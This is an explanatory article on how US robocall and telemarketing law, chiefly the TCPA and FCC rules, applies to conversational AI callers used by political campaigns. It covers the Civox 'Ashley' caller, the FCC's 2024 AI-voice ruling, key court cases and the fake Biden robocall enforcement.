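# How Robocall and Telemarketing Law Applies to AI That Talks to Voters

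## How American law regulates automated calls and texts

Robocall law in the United States covers telephone calls that machines dial or speak and text messages that machines send. Its main statute is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone networks, writes the detailed rules under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a background report for members of Congress, puts April 2026 robocalls at 4.2 billion, or about 13 for each person in the country. Many of these calls are lawful, and some come from political campaigns.

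Campaigns can now also use conversational AI, software that generates its own replies in a spoken or written exchange. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) has no category for political calls as such, or for calls in which the caller argues with a voter. The rules for a call made by such software depend on what equipment dialled the number, whether a live person is speaking, whether the call is meant to sell something, and what kind of line it reaches.

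### The three triggers

The TCPA, codified in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, imposes duties on callers who use an autodialer, use an artificial or prerecorded voice, or make a telephone solicitation. Each of these triggers duties on its own, and a single call can involve all three.

An autodialer is equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. Callers need the prior express consent of the person called before using one to reach a mobile phone, an emergency line, a patient's room in a hospital or care home, or any service that charges the recipient for the call. Emergency calls are exempt, and the restriction does not cover ordinary residential landlines. It concerns only the dialing, so it applies even when a human volunteer does all the talking. It also applies to autodialed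 texts, because the FCC treats a text as a kind of call. It is less clear how much modern equipment meets the definition, since the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2021 and campaigns generally dial from lists of known voters.

For conversational AI that speaks, the important restriction is the one on calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The statute does not define that phrase, but the FCC declared in 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial. Calls with such a voice need consent on every line that the autodialer rule protects, and also on residential landlines unless the FCC grants an exemption. The restriction applies however the number is dialled, so a volunteer who dials a mobile number by hand and then passes the conversation to a synthetic voice has made a restricted call.

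The ban on artificial or prerecorded voices covers "any call" to a mobile phone, but on residential lines it covers calls that use the voice "to deliver a message". A defendant could argue that a two-way conversation does not deliver a message, but this would help only with calls to residential lines, where political callers already have an exemption.

A telephone solicitation is a call or message that encourages the "purchase or rental of, or investment in, property, goods, or services". The definition applies regardless of the equipment or voice used, so it covers a salesperson who dials by hand. It excludes calls to people who have invited them or who have an established business relationship with the caller, and calls by tax-exempt nonprofit organisations. Solicitors may not call residential subscribers before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., and they may not call numbers on the National Do Not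 Call Registry, the federal list of people who do not want sales calls. The FCC also applies these limits to mobile numbers.

A caller who complies with one set of rules can still violate another. The statute expressly provides that its do-not-call provisions do not permit any call that its autodialer and artificial-voice provisions prohibit.

### Two levels of consent

The FCC's main regulation under the TCPA, 47 CFR § 64.1200 (eCFR, *Delivery restrictions*), distinguishes two levels of consent.

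Automated calls and texts that contain advertising or telemarketing generally require prior express written consent, which is a signed agreement. The agreement must give the number the seller may call. It must also plainly disclose that the signer is authorising automated marketing calls and that nobody has to sign to buy something. The signature can be electronic.

Prior express consent is the ordinary kind, and the regulation does not define it. The person must have agreed before the call but does not need to have signed anything.

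A call that asks for a vote advertises no goods or services, so consent is enough even if it is not in writing. The summary of the Congressional Research Service report omits this distinction and describes automated calls to any mobile phone as generally illegal without "prior express written consent". Later, the report limits the requirement for written consent to calls that contain an advertisement, as the regulation does, and says that oral consent is enough for texts that are not telemarketing.

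A supporter who tells a canvasser that automated calls are fine, and gives a mobile number for them, has provided all the consent that a political call needs, though the campaign would be wise to keep a record. The consent must come from the person called, so buying a number from a data broker does not give the campaign consent to call it.

### Political calls by type of line

A campaign needs prior express consent before it uses an autodialer or an artificial voice to reach a mobile phone, even for a single call. Congress let the FCC exempt calls that cost the mobile subscriber nothing, and the FCC has exempted package delivery notices, fraud alerts from banks, messages from healthcare providers and certain calls about the billing of prisoners' collect calls. As of July 2026, the regulation had no such exemption for political calls. In October the FCC was considering a conservative group's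 request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

The rules for residential landlines are looser. The statute also bans artificial and prerecorded voices on these lines without consent, but it lets the FCC exempt noncommercial calls, and the FCC has done so. Under the exemption, a campaign may make up to three such calls to a residential line without consent in any consecutive 30-day period, if it honours requests to stop. Because the period is rolling, a campaign that made such calls to a house on 10, 20 and 30 October would need consent to make another on 3 November. The limit applies to each caller separately, so a candidate, a party and an outside group can each make three calls.

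The numerical limit comes from the TRACED Act, a 2019 statute that amended the TCPA. The act requires every exemption of this kind to specify who may call, whom they may call and how many times. A notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, later required callers to comply with the resulting limits and offer a way to opt out.

Summaries of the law often omit the three-call limit on non-advertising calls to landlines that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. According to the Congressional Research Service report, for example, the TCPA does not restrict non-advertising prerecorded or autodialed calls to landlines. That is correct for autodialed calls with a live speaker, but for calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice it is correct only up to the third call. The FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, a consumer guide that the agency last reviewed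 in March 2025, does include the limit.

For political calls and texts that sell nothing, the consent rules come out like this:

| How the campaign makes contact | Mobile phone | Residential landline |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial or prerecorded voice | Prior express consent | No consent for three calls in any 30 days; prior express consent after that |
| Autodialer, with a live person speaking | Prior express consent | No consent |
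| Autodialed text | Prior express consent | Not applicable |
| A person dials by hand and speaks | No consent | No consent |
| A person sends a text by hand | No consent | Not applicable |

Therefore, when a phone bank that dials by hand replaces its volunteers with conversational AI, it moves from the fourth row of the table to the first, even if the script and voter list stay the same.

People can move a landline number to a mobile phone, and a campaign working from an old list may not know. The regulation protects a caller who unknowingly makes a voice call to such a number within 15 days of the switch, as long as the number is not already on the Registry or the caller's own do-not-call list. After 15 days, the mobile rule applies in full.

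### Why the Do Not Call Registry does not stop campaigns

The FCC's consumer guide describes campaign calls and texts as exempt from the Do Not Call Registry. The exemption comes from the definition of a telephone solicitation, not from a special clause for politics. A call that urges someone to vote, or to change their mind about a candidate, falls outside the definition because it does not encourage them to buy, rent or invest in anything.

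A campaign call to sell merchandise would probably count as a solicitation and fall outside the exclusion. If the call used an artificial voice, the campaign would probably also need written consent. A request for a donation seems different, since a gift is not a purchase in the ordinary sense of the word.

The limit on calling hours depends on the same definition, so this federal regulation does not stop a political caller from ringing at ten at night. State law may do so, because the TCPA lets states impose stricter rules within their borders on autodialers, artificial voices and solicitations.

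A voter can still ask a particular campaign to stop calling. A campaign that uses the landline exemption must keep its own do-not-call list, with a written policy and staff trained to use it. It must act on a request within ten business days and honour it for five years. The request binds the organisation that made the call or had a vendor make it, and normally no other, so a household that wants no calls before an election has to ask each organisation separately. The federal rule applies this duty only to telemarketing and to exempt calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, so a campaign whose volunteers speak live does not have to keep a list under it.

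### What the caller must disclose

Every artificial or prerecorded voice message must begin by identifying the person or organisation responsible for the call. The caller must give a telephone number during or after the message. These duties apply to calls to both mobile phones and landlines, even if the recipient has consented. They do not apply to texts, because the provision that creates them covers only voice messages.

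On exempt landline calls, the caller must also offer an automated way to opt out, by voice or by pressing a key, within two seconds of identifying itself, with brief instructions. If the voter opts out, the system must record the number on the do-not-call list and end the call at once. A message left on an answering machine must include a toll-free number that leads to the same opt-out mechanism. A political call made to a mobile phone with consent does not need this mechanism.

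The regulation also requires an exempt landline caller to give "the name of the individual caller" and the name of the organisation behind the call. It has no instruction for calls on which no individual is speaking, so a campaign might just give an invented first name. More generally, the identification rules concern who is responsible for a call, and none of them requires the caller to disclose that the voice belongs to software.

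### How a voter withdraws consent

Voters can withdraw their consent to any call that requires it, including most automated political calls to mobile phones. The rules for doing so changed on 25 November 2026, and much of the published guidance is now out of date.

Under the older rule, a person could revoke consent in any reasonable manner. The FCC's consumer guide gives two examples: replying "stop" to a text and asking during a voice call not to be called again. The caller had ten business days to comply and could not insist on one method.

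In 2024 the FCC added a rule, known in the industry as "revoke-all", under which a request to stop one type of message would end all robocalls and robotexts from that caller. It never took effect. Shortly before the rule was due to start on 11 April 2025, the FCC delayed it for a year. In January 2026 the FCC pushed the date back again, to 31 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reported in *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule* (2026). The commissioners then voted 3–0 on 30 September 2026 to replace the rule. According to Gayed (2026), in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, this also ended the January deadline.

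Wiley's alert of 13 November 2026, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, describes the replacement rule. A caller may treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category of message, while an opt-out from a marketing message still ends all marketing from the caller. The rule counts any call or text without advertising or telemarketing as informational, which on its wording includes a call meant to change someone's vote. So if a voter replies "stop" to a reminder about polling hours, the campaign might conclude that it can still make persuasion calls to that voter. Whether it can will depend largely on how finely a campaign may divide its messages into categories.

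The other change, which affects conversation more directly, lets a caller choose a single method of opting out if it discloses the method clearly on the call or in the text. The method can be an automated voice or keypress mechanism, a set of standard reply words such as "stop" and "unsubscribe", or a website or telephone number. The caller then need not act on requests made in any other way.

A voter who once agreed to calls on a mobile phone might tell the software during an argument never to call again. The older rule treated this as a withdrawal of consent. Under the new rule, a campaign that has properly designated a website for opt-out requests does not have to treat it that way, even though software that can debate tax policy could presumably understand the request. A campaign that has not designated an opt-out method must still accept any reasonable request.

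These rules may change again soon. The FCC is taking reply comments until 28 December 2026 on whether callers should have to act on an opt-out in less than ten business days, whether texting systems must accept replies, whether callers should have to offer a revoke-all option, and how an opt-out should affect a caller's affiliates.

### Who can enforce the rules

A campaign's lawyers are likely to worry most about private lawsuits. Someone who receives a call that violates the autodialer or artificial-voice provisions can sue for $500 per violation without showing any loss, or for their actual loss if it is greater. The court may triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly, so damages usually range from $500 to $1,500 a call. A campaign that made 10,000 unlawful calls could owe between $5 million and $15 million.

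Suits under the do-not-call provisions are harder to bring. The plaintiff must have received more than one unlawful call from the same organisation within twelve months, and the caller has a defence if it took due care to put reasonable procedures in place. The identification duties are based on another subsection, which has no damages clause of its own, so they may depend more on public enforcement.

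State attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents over a "pattern or practice" of unlawful calls. They can seek the same $500 per violation, which the court may likewise triple. They must sue in federal court and notify the FCC, normally beforehand. They cannot start a case against a defendant whom the FCC is already suing over the same violations.

The FCC can impose fines and add up to $10,000 for an intentional violation. It must issue the required notice within one year of an ordinary violation or four years of an intentional one. But it cannot go to court to collect. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FCC must refer unpaid fines to the Department of Justice, which actively pursued two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023. A private class action therefore seems a more credible threat to a solvent campaign than a federal fine.

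### Who decides what the statute means

Much of the law described so far is the FCC's interpretation of short phrases in the 1991 TCPA, including its positions that a text is a call and that an AI voice is artificial. Until 2025, most courts that heard TCPA suits had to accept such interpretations because of the Hobbs Act, which sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the federal courts of appeals. By the law firm Troutman's count, seven of those courts had concluded that district courts, where ordinary TCPA suits begin, could not depart from the FCC's interpretation.

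The Supreme Court rejected that conclusion on 20 June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corporation*. The case concerned faxes, which the TCPA also regulates. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025) explains that a business that faxes unsolicited advertisements must include an opt-out notice, and that a recipient who gets no notice can sue. During McLaughlin's suit, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine" under the statute, and the lower courts treated the ruling as binding.

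The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* summarizes the holding that district courts in civil enforcement proceedings must interpret the law for themselves, with "appropriate respect" for the agency's view. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, which allows those courts to decide "whether an agency's interpretation of the relevant statute is correct".

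In *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*, Tifft (2025) calls the decision a seismic shift and argues that it gives defendants powerful new tools. It does give them some, since a campaign sued over AI calls can now ask the judge to disregard the FCC's 2024 ruling and hold that the statute doesn't cover a voice that responds in real time. But McLaughlin was the plaintiff and won the chance to show that the FCC had read the TCPA too narrowly, and voters who sue can use the decision in the same way.

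Some of the FCC's rules are more vulnerable in court than others. The landline exemption looks fairly secure because Congress expressly authorized the agency to create it. The ruling on AI voices has no such authorization, so it depends on whether judges agree that a synthetic voice is "artificial". That reading at least fits the word's ordinary meaning.

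## AI voice calls that hold a conversation

In December 2023, before the FCC had ruled on AI voices, Shamaine Daniels's congressional campaign in Pennsylvania began using one to call voters. Daniels was seeking the Democratic nomination to run against the Republican congressman Scott Perry. The caller, "Ashley", was a program from the startup Civox that could hold a conversation about Daniels with whoever answered.

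### How Ashley worked

An ordinary robocall plays the same recording to everyone. Ashley instead used the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT to generate its responses during the call, and The Japan Times (2023) reported that none of them were canned or prerecorded. It could supposedly hold any number of these conversations at once. According to a Reuters story that ACHE reposted, the software also used voters' profiles to steer each conversation towards the issues they cared about.

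Software that composes its own answers can get them wrong. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*, an Associated Press story by Swenson, describes a test in which Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information once the conversation went off topic.

The calls began with the voice introducing itself as "an artificial intelligence volunteer for Shamaine Daniels' run for Congress", according to the news story *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller*. The campaign disclosed voluntarily that the voice was software, since no federal rule required it to. The rules did require the call to identify whoever was responsible for it, and the introduction largely met this requirement. Atoll Times' *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (2023) quotes one person who liked that the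 call "didn't try to fool me".

Ashley made thousands of calls in its first weekend, according to PoliticsPA's *PA-10*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023) describes the recipients as likely primary voters. No precise total seems to be public. Civox's chief executive, Ilya Mouzykantskii, told Reuters that the company aimed to reach tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of the year, then less than three weeks away.

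In mid-March 2024, five weeks after the FCC released its ruling, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) still described Ashley as making calls for Daniels. Under the FCC's interpretation, any of those calls to mobile phones required consent, and it is unclear whether the campaign had it. Daniels lost the primary that April.

Documented cases of AI phone canvassing or polling from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Coverage of the 2026 midterms is mostly about texting. Javaid's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes text bots that campaigns have trained to sound like the candidate, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that use AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Campaigns have a legal reason to prefer texting, because a text that a person sends by hand needs no consent, while an AI voice call to a mobile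 phone does. Voters' reluctance to answer calls from unknown numbers may matter just as much.

### The FCC's 2024 ruling

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, about three weeks before Ashley's first calls. It said its authority already covered programs that talk "as though they were live human callers". In January 2024, 26 state attorneys general urged the FCC to treat every AI-generated voice as artificial. New Hampshire voters received the fake Biden calls that same month.

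The result was the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC 24-17, 2024). The commissioners adopted it unanimously on 2 February and released it on 8 February, with immediate effect. It is a declaratory ruling, which interprets the existing statute rather than creating a new rule, so in the FCC's view the TCPA already covered Ashley's calls in December.

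The statute does not define "artificial", but the FCC held that AI voice messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". That reasoning applies however natural the voice sounds, and whether it copies a real person or belongs to an invented one like Ashley.

Under the FCC's ruling, a call uses a prerecorded voice if software listens to what someone says and picks a recorded clip in reply. The law firm HWG (2024) gives this as an example of what the ruling covers. A vendor therefore can't avoid the consent rule by having actors record every sentence and using software only to choose which one to play.

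In the passage most important for a caller like Ashley, the FCC said that the TCPA has no exception for "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". It gave the practical reason that such an exception would invite unscrupulous businesses to exploit any perceived ambiguity. It did not analyse at length whether a good enough conversation might fall outside the statute's wording.

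The FCC accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but it requires consent for those calls too, so that people can choose whether to get them. It cited Congress's 1991 finding that residential subscribers consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". Ashley was therefore not exempt just because it disclosed that it was software.

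The FCC's ruling applies to "current" AI technologies, a word that LexBlog (2024) interprets as leaving slight room for future technologies to fall outside it. Any such exception would be narrow, because the FCC's reason is that no person is speaking, and that will remain true however well future software talks.

A more serious weakness is that, as the FCC noted, no commenter opposed its conclusions, so it never had to answer a company with a real interest in defending conversational calls. The closest it had come was a dispute over an older technology.

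### The Soundboard decision

Soundboard software lets a call-centre worker talk to people by playing recorded clips. The worker listens to each answer and presses a button to play the next clip. In 2009, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own rule on sales calls, said these calls did not count as prerecorded messages. This gave sellers some official support for treating them as live calls until 2016, when staff reversed their view. A court upheld the reversal in 2017 (Hutnik, 2017, *Judge Upholds FTC Staff Opinion that Avatar Calls are Prerecorded Messages*).

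*Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC*, decided in the Western District of Oklahoma in 2019, was a TCPA case about calls selling home security systems. Yodel Technologies made the calls for NorthStar, using workers in India and a recorded voice that introduced itself as Amy, among other names. Robert Braver, who received one of the calls, asked twice which company was calling. In reply, he heard recordings asking whether he was a US citizen and whether his home had at least two bedrooms. He sued, and the judge held both companies liable.

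Yodel and NorthStar asked the FCC for a different answer. Yodel also said its system used AI to bring up the best responses at the right moment, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2019). The industry had a respectable argument, which appeared in an article in Call Center Times. It was roughly that the rules make recorded calls offer an automated opt-out because a recording can't hear someone say "stop calling me", but a soundboard worker can, so a soundboard call is not the sort of call the rules describe.

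In December 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau, a staff office, rejected the petitions (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions*). It said that having a live agent select the recordings "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a recorded voice. The commissioners adopted that reasoning for AI in 2024.

The soundboard reasoning carries over well in one respect. If a call needs consent even when a human operator listens throughout, it is hard to see why a call with no human operator should not. But Amy's lines were recordings, so nobody in the soundboard dispute had to decide what "artificial" means. Ashley's sentences did not exist until the voter had spoken, so whether those calls need consent depends entirely on the meaning of that word.

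Since November 2026, a caller who has properly designated another opt-out method, such as a website, need not act on a spoken request to stop. A campaign that relies on this rule would find it hard to argue that its conversational AI should be treated like a live caller because the software can usually understand such requests.

### The argument that a conversation is different

A campaign's lawyer could argue that Congress was worried about a different kind of call in 1991. The Senate report on the bill criticized automated calls because they could interact only in preprogrammed ways, did not let the caller feel the customer's frustration, filled up answering machines, and held the line after the customer had hung up. A conversational program answers questions, and its makers can have it end the call when the voter wants to, but it can still fill up a voicemail box.

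The defendants in *Braver* made a version of this argument. The judge replied that the recording of Braver's call showed the kind of preprogrammed and meaningless interaction that the Senate had described. That reasoning wouldn't apply to software that tells a voter which campaign is calling and where the candidate stands on taxes. But the judge also gave a broader answer, that the statute's words were clear and left no reason to consult the Senate report.

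The defendants also argued from the statute's text. The landline provision bans using a recorded or artificial voice "to deliver a message", and they said that an exchange of many short clips delivers multiple messages. The Western District of Oklahoma judge replied that the singular in federal statutes normally includes the plural, just as someone asked whether there was a thunderstorm yesterday would say yes even if there were two. The defendants objected that callers would then have to identify themselves before every clip, but the judge didn't consider this a reason to depart from the text's clear meaning.

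Most judges would probably say that a call urging people to vote for Daniels delivers a message, even if it also takes questions. A campaign that won this point would escape only the three-call limit on landlines.

The remaining question is whether an AI voice is "artificial". The FCC cited one decision in support of its reading, *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC* (2023), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court wrote that an artificial voice is a human-sounding one "originated by artificial intelligence". That directly supports the FCC's reading, but the case had nothing to do with AI calls. Lucine Trim had received marketing texts and argued that the written words were a "voice". The court held that a voice must be audible and said it did not need to define "artificial". It made the remark about AI later, in answer to a side argument, so the remark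 does not bind other judges.

The same opinion gives defendants a cleverer argument, that AI-generated speech is not a "voice" at all. To show that a voice is audible, the Ninth Circuit quoted a dictionary that defines it as sound from the human larynx, which software does not have. But read literally, that definition would leave "artificial voice" with almost nothing to refer to, and courts try to avoid readings that make a statute's words meaningless.

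Trim argued that the ban was aimed at calls without an agent, where people get a static, one-sided message and nobody can respond to their questions or frustration. The court declined to consider this argument because it found the text clear. Both sides could use the argument in a dispute over conversational AI, which has no agent but isn't static or one-sided.

The defendants in *Braver* also raised a harder case than Ashley, warning that a broad reading would cover a disabled telemarketer who speaks through a voice generator. The judge set this example aside as too remote from a case about recordings. The FCC's test does not clearly settle it either, because a person chooses every word but a machine makes the sound. In conversational AI, software chooses the words and makes the sound.

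### When a person speaks first

A January 2026 Ninth Circuit decision, *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, gives campaigns a more promising way around the consent rule. The party had texted Jacob Howard, an Arizona man, a video of Ivanka Trump encouraging people to vote early. Howard sued, arguing that the video contained a recorded voice. He lost, two judges to one, because he had to tap the video to play it. The majority read the statute as covering an artificial or recorded voice only when the caller uses it to begin the call.

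Under this reading, a call from Ashley would still need consent, since the synthetic voice is the first thing the voter hears. So would a call that a volunteer dials by hand to a mobile number, if the software gives the greeting. MediaPost's *Court Sides With RNC In Battle Over Video Texting* reports that the majority compared Howard's text to a call in which "a live caller offers to play an artificial or prerecorded voice". If a volunteer said hello, asked whether the voter had a few minutes, and only then brought in the software, a campaign would say that the volunteer had done much the same.

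It could also cite an October 2025 case from a federal trial court in Illinois. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes how a man spoke to a live operator, then heard a recording when the operator tried to transfer him. The court found no violation.

These decisions can be reconciled with the Soundboard decision, because every call in the NorthStar campaign began with a recording. They are harder to reconcile with the FCC's hostility to substitutes for live agents, and they do not bind courts elsewhere. Backman and Taub (2026), in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*, write that *Howard* appears to be the first federal appellate decision to draw the line so clearly. A campaign that relied on it nationwide would take a considerable risk. It would also need a person to open every call, losing some of the scale that makes the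 software attractive.

### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a call from conversational AI uses an artificial voice. Under the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin*, a court that decides this question will not have to follow the FCC's interpretation.

Judges have already used that freedom to disagree about whether a text counts as a "telephone call" in do-not-call suits. A federal court in Texas held in January 2026 that it does, JD Supra reports. Weeks later a court in Georgia dismissed claims over texts, in one of several such decisions that Hogan Lovells describes. Judges could divide over AI voices too, but that seems less likely, because calling a synthetic voice "artificial" is ordinary English, whereas few people would say they "called" someone they had texted.

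A plaintiff also has to show that the voice was artificial. In *Blair v. Assurance IQ*, which the law firm Manatt discusses in *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*, the judge let the suit proceed partly because the speaker's tone, cadence and timing sounded unnatural. Better software will make such clues rarer. Ashley's introduction would have settled the question because its first sentence disclosed that the caller was an AI. Such a disclosure gives voters their best evidence, so a campaign that doesn't make one may be harder to sue.

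### What 50,000 calls could cost

Suppose a campaign uses conversational AI to call 50,000 voters once each, 40,000 on mobile phones and 10,000 on residential landlines. None of the voters has consented, and the AI voice starts speaking as soon as the voter answers. At the pace Civox was aiming for in 2023, the calls would take a few days at most.

If the FCC's reading holds, all 40,000 mobile calls are unlawful, and the campaign owes $20 million at $500 per call. That rises to $60 million if the court finds that the campaign acted willfully or knowingly and triples the award. The judge in *Blair* dismissed a claim for triple damages because the plaintiff had not alleged enough to show such knowledge. After the 2024 ruling, a campaign that buys AI calls will find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

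The 10,000 landline calls can be lawful, even with the same software and script, if the campaign meets the conditions of the landline exemption. Calling every landline a fourth time within 30 days would add between $5 million and $15 million in potential liability.

In real cases, the number of calls at issue tends to fall between the dialling and the verdict. Yodel's records for the NorthStar campaign listed about 78 million calls, but Braver's expert excluded every call in which a recorded message might not have played, leaving 252,765 in dispute. At $500 per call, that is still about $126 million.

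Hiring a vendor would not necessarily protect the campaign. NorthStar made none of the calls, and Yodel had assured it that the calls complied with the TCPA. The Western District of Oklahoma judge held NorthStar liable anyway, because it had reviewed the script, chosen the postal codes to call and told Yodel when to speed up or pause. A campaign that gives a company like Civox its candidate's positions and a list of voters, and decides how many to call each day, would have similar control.

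## The fake Biden calls and the record of enforcement

On Sunday 21 January 2024, while Shamaine Daniels's campaign was using Ashley in Pennsylvania, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The state's presidential primary was two days away. The voice told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. In fact, people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

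The calls led to two FCC cases, a criminal trial and a civil suit. All four dealt mainly with deception, and none seriously tested whether a campaign needs consent before using AI software to try to persuade a voter.

### How Kramer made the calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Kramer said he acted alone, according to Fortune (2024), and the Phillips campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

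The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) bases its account on emails, texts and an interview with Kramer. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Kramer had written it himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions of the recording, made with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

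Kramer sent the recording to a robocall company, Voice Broadcasting, with a list of likely Democratic voters and a number to display as the caller ID. The number belonged to Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he had found Sullivan's in federal election filings.

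Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence in a different voice, telling listeners to press two or call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. The calls were scheduled to start at 6:15 p.m., and by 7:12 the company had placed 9,581 of them. Sullivan was out to dinner and had to go home to deal with the people calling back.

The plaintiffs in the civil suit put the total higher, at 13,235, apparently relying on figures that the carrier Lingo Telecom gave the FCC. The FCC did not verify that number.

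The fake Biden message was a recording, so unlike Ashley, it could not answer anyone. Kramer told Voice Broadcasting to play it to answering machines as well as to people. The TCPA restricts both prerecorded and artificial voices, so a court could apply the consent rule to these calls without deciding whether an AI voice is "artificial".

### How investigators traced them

The magician later said that Kramer had told him nobody could trace the calls because they were spoofed. Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen, but the phone companies that carry the call still have records of where it came from. In a traceback, investigators start with a suspicious call and ask each company in turn where it got the call, until they reach the first provider and its customer. In the United States, a phone industry consortium called the Industry Traceback Group does this.

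The consortium's records showed that Lingo was the first provider for some of the calls, and Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, which had the same owners, had used its equipment on Kramer's behalf. Life's response to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, so investigators apparently had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls. The magician did not go public until 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

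Lingo could have caught the false number before the calls went out. American carriers use a caller authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the first provider attaches a digital signature to each call and the receiving provider checks it. In the signature, the first provider grades the call A if it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number, B if it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and C if it can confirm only where the call entered its network.

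Lingo gave Kramer's calls an A without establishing that its customer had any connection with Sullivan's number. The system therefore made the calls look more trustworthy than they would have without a signature. It also works only on networks that use internet protocol, and the FCC has declined to require anything similar for texts, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Even when everyone follows the rules, neither tool shows whether AI is speaking. The signature concerns the number, and the provider attaches it before anyone speaks. A traceback follows the call's route through the network. If a campaign used conversational AI to call from its own number, the calls could correctly get an A, and a traceback would lead to the campaign without revealing whether the voice was AI.

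To identify an AI voice, someone has to examine the audio or ask the people who made the call. In New Hampshire, the security company Pindrop analysed the recording and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs's software, and the magician described how he had made it. Thousands of people had heard that recording, but each conversation with Ashley is different, and there may be no copy unless the campaign or the voter keeps one.

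### The FCC's case against Kramer

The $6 million penalty is based on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Spoofing without that intent is legal, so a doctor can call from a personal phone and display the office number.

The FCC easily found that the first part was met, because Kramer had deliberately chosen Sullivan's number and told Voice Broadcasting to use it. On intent, the FCC applied the common-law test for fraud but dropped the requirement that someone acted on the lie. It needed to show only that Kramer had knowingly made a false statement about something important and meant to deceive people. The cloned voice was evidence of fraud because it falsely suggested that Biden had recorded the message. The FCC also found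 that Kramer intended to harm both the voters and Sullivan, who had to deal with confused people calling back.

The FCC set the amount by charging $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer confirmed receiving the notice of the proposed penalty but offered no defence.

The FCC's case did not depend on whether voters had consented to the calls. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of violating the TCPA's limits on robocalls. The FCC had practical reasons to prefer the spoofing law. Under the consent rule, it would have had to distinguish calls to mobile phones from calls to landlines, where political callers have an exemption, and answer any claim that voters had agreed to the calls.

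Kramer would have broken the same law if he had hired a human impressionist and changed nothing else. A campaign that displays its own number and uses an AI voice to argue honestly for its candidate does not break that law, even if it calls a million people who never agreed to be called. The Kramer penalty therefore has little bearing on a caller like Ashley.

The case against Lingo was even narrower. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for breaking the caller authentication rules, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. It also agreed to check more carefully who its customers are and whether they may use the numbers they display. These duties are the same whether a person, a recording or conversational AI makes the calls.

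### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under its election laws. He went to trial in Belknap County on 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted him of all 22 counts.

Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics, and he called the calls "my one good deed this year". His legal defence relied more on the status of the primary. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, but the state voted early anyway, Ramer (2025) explains in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer argued that the primary was therefore a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. His lawyers added that the recording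 did not include Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

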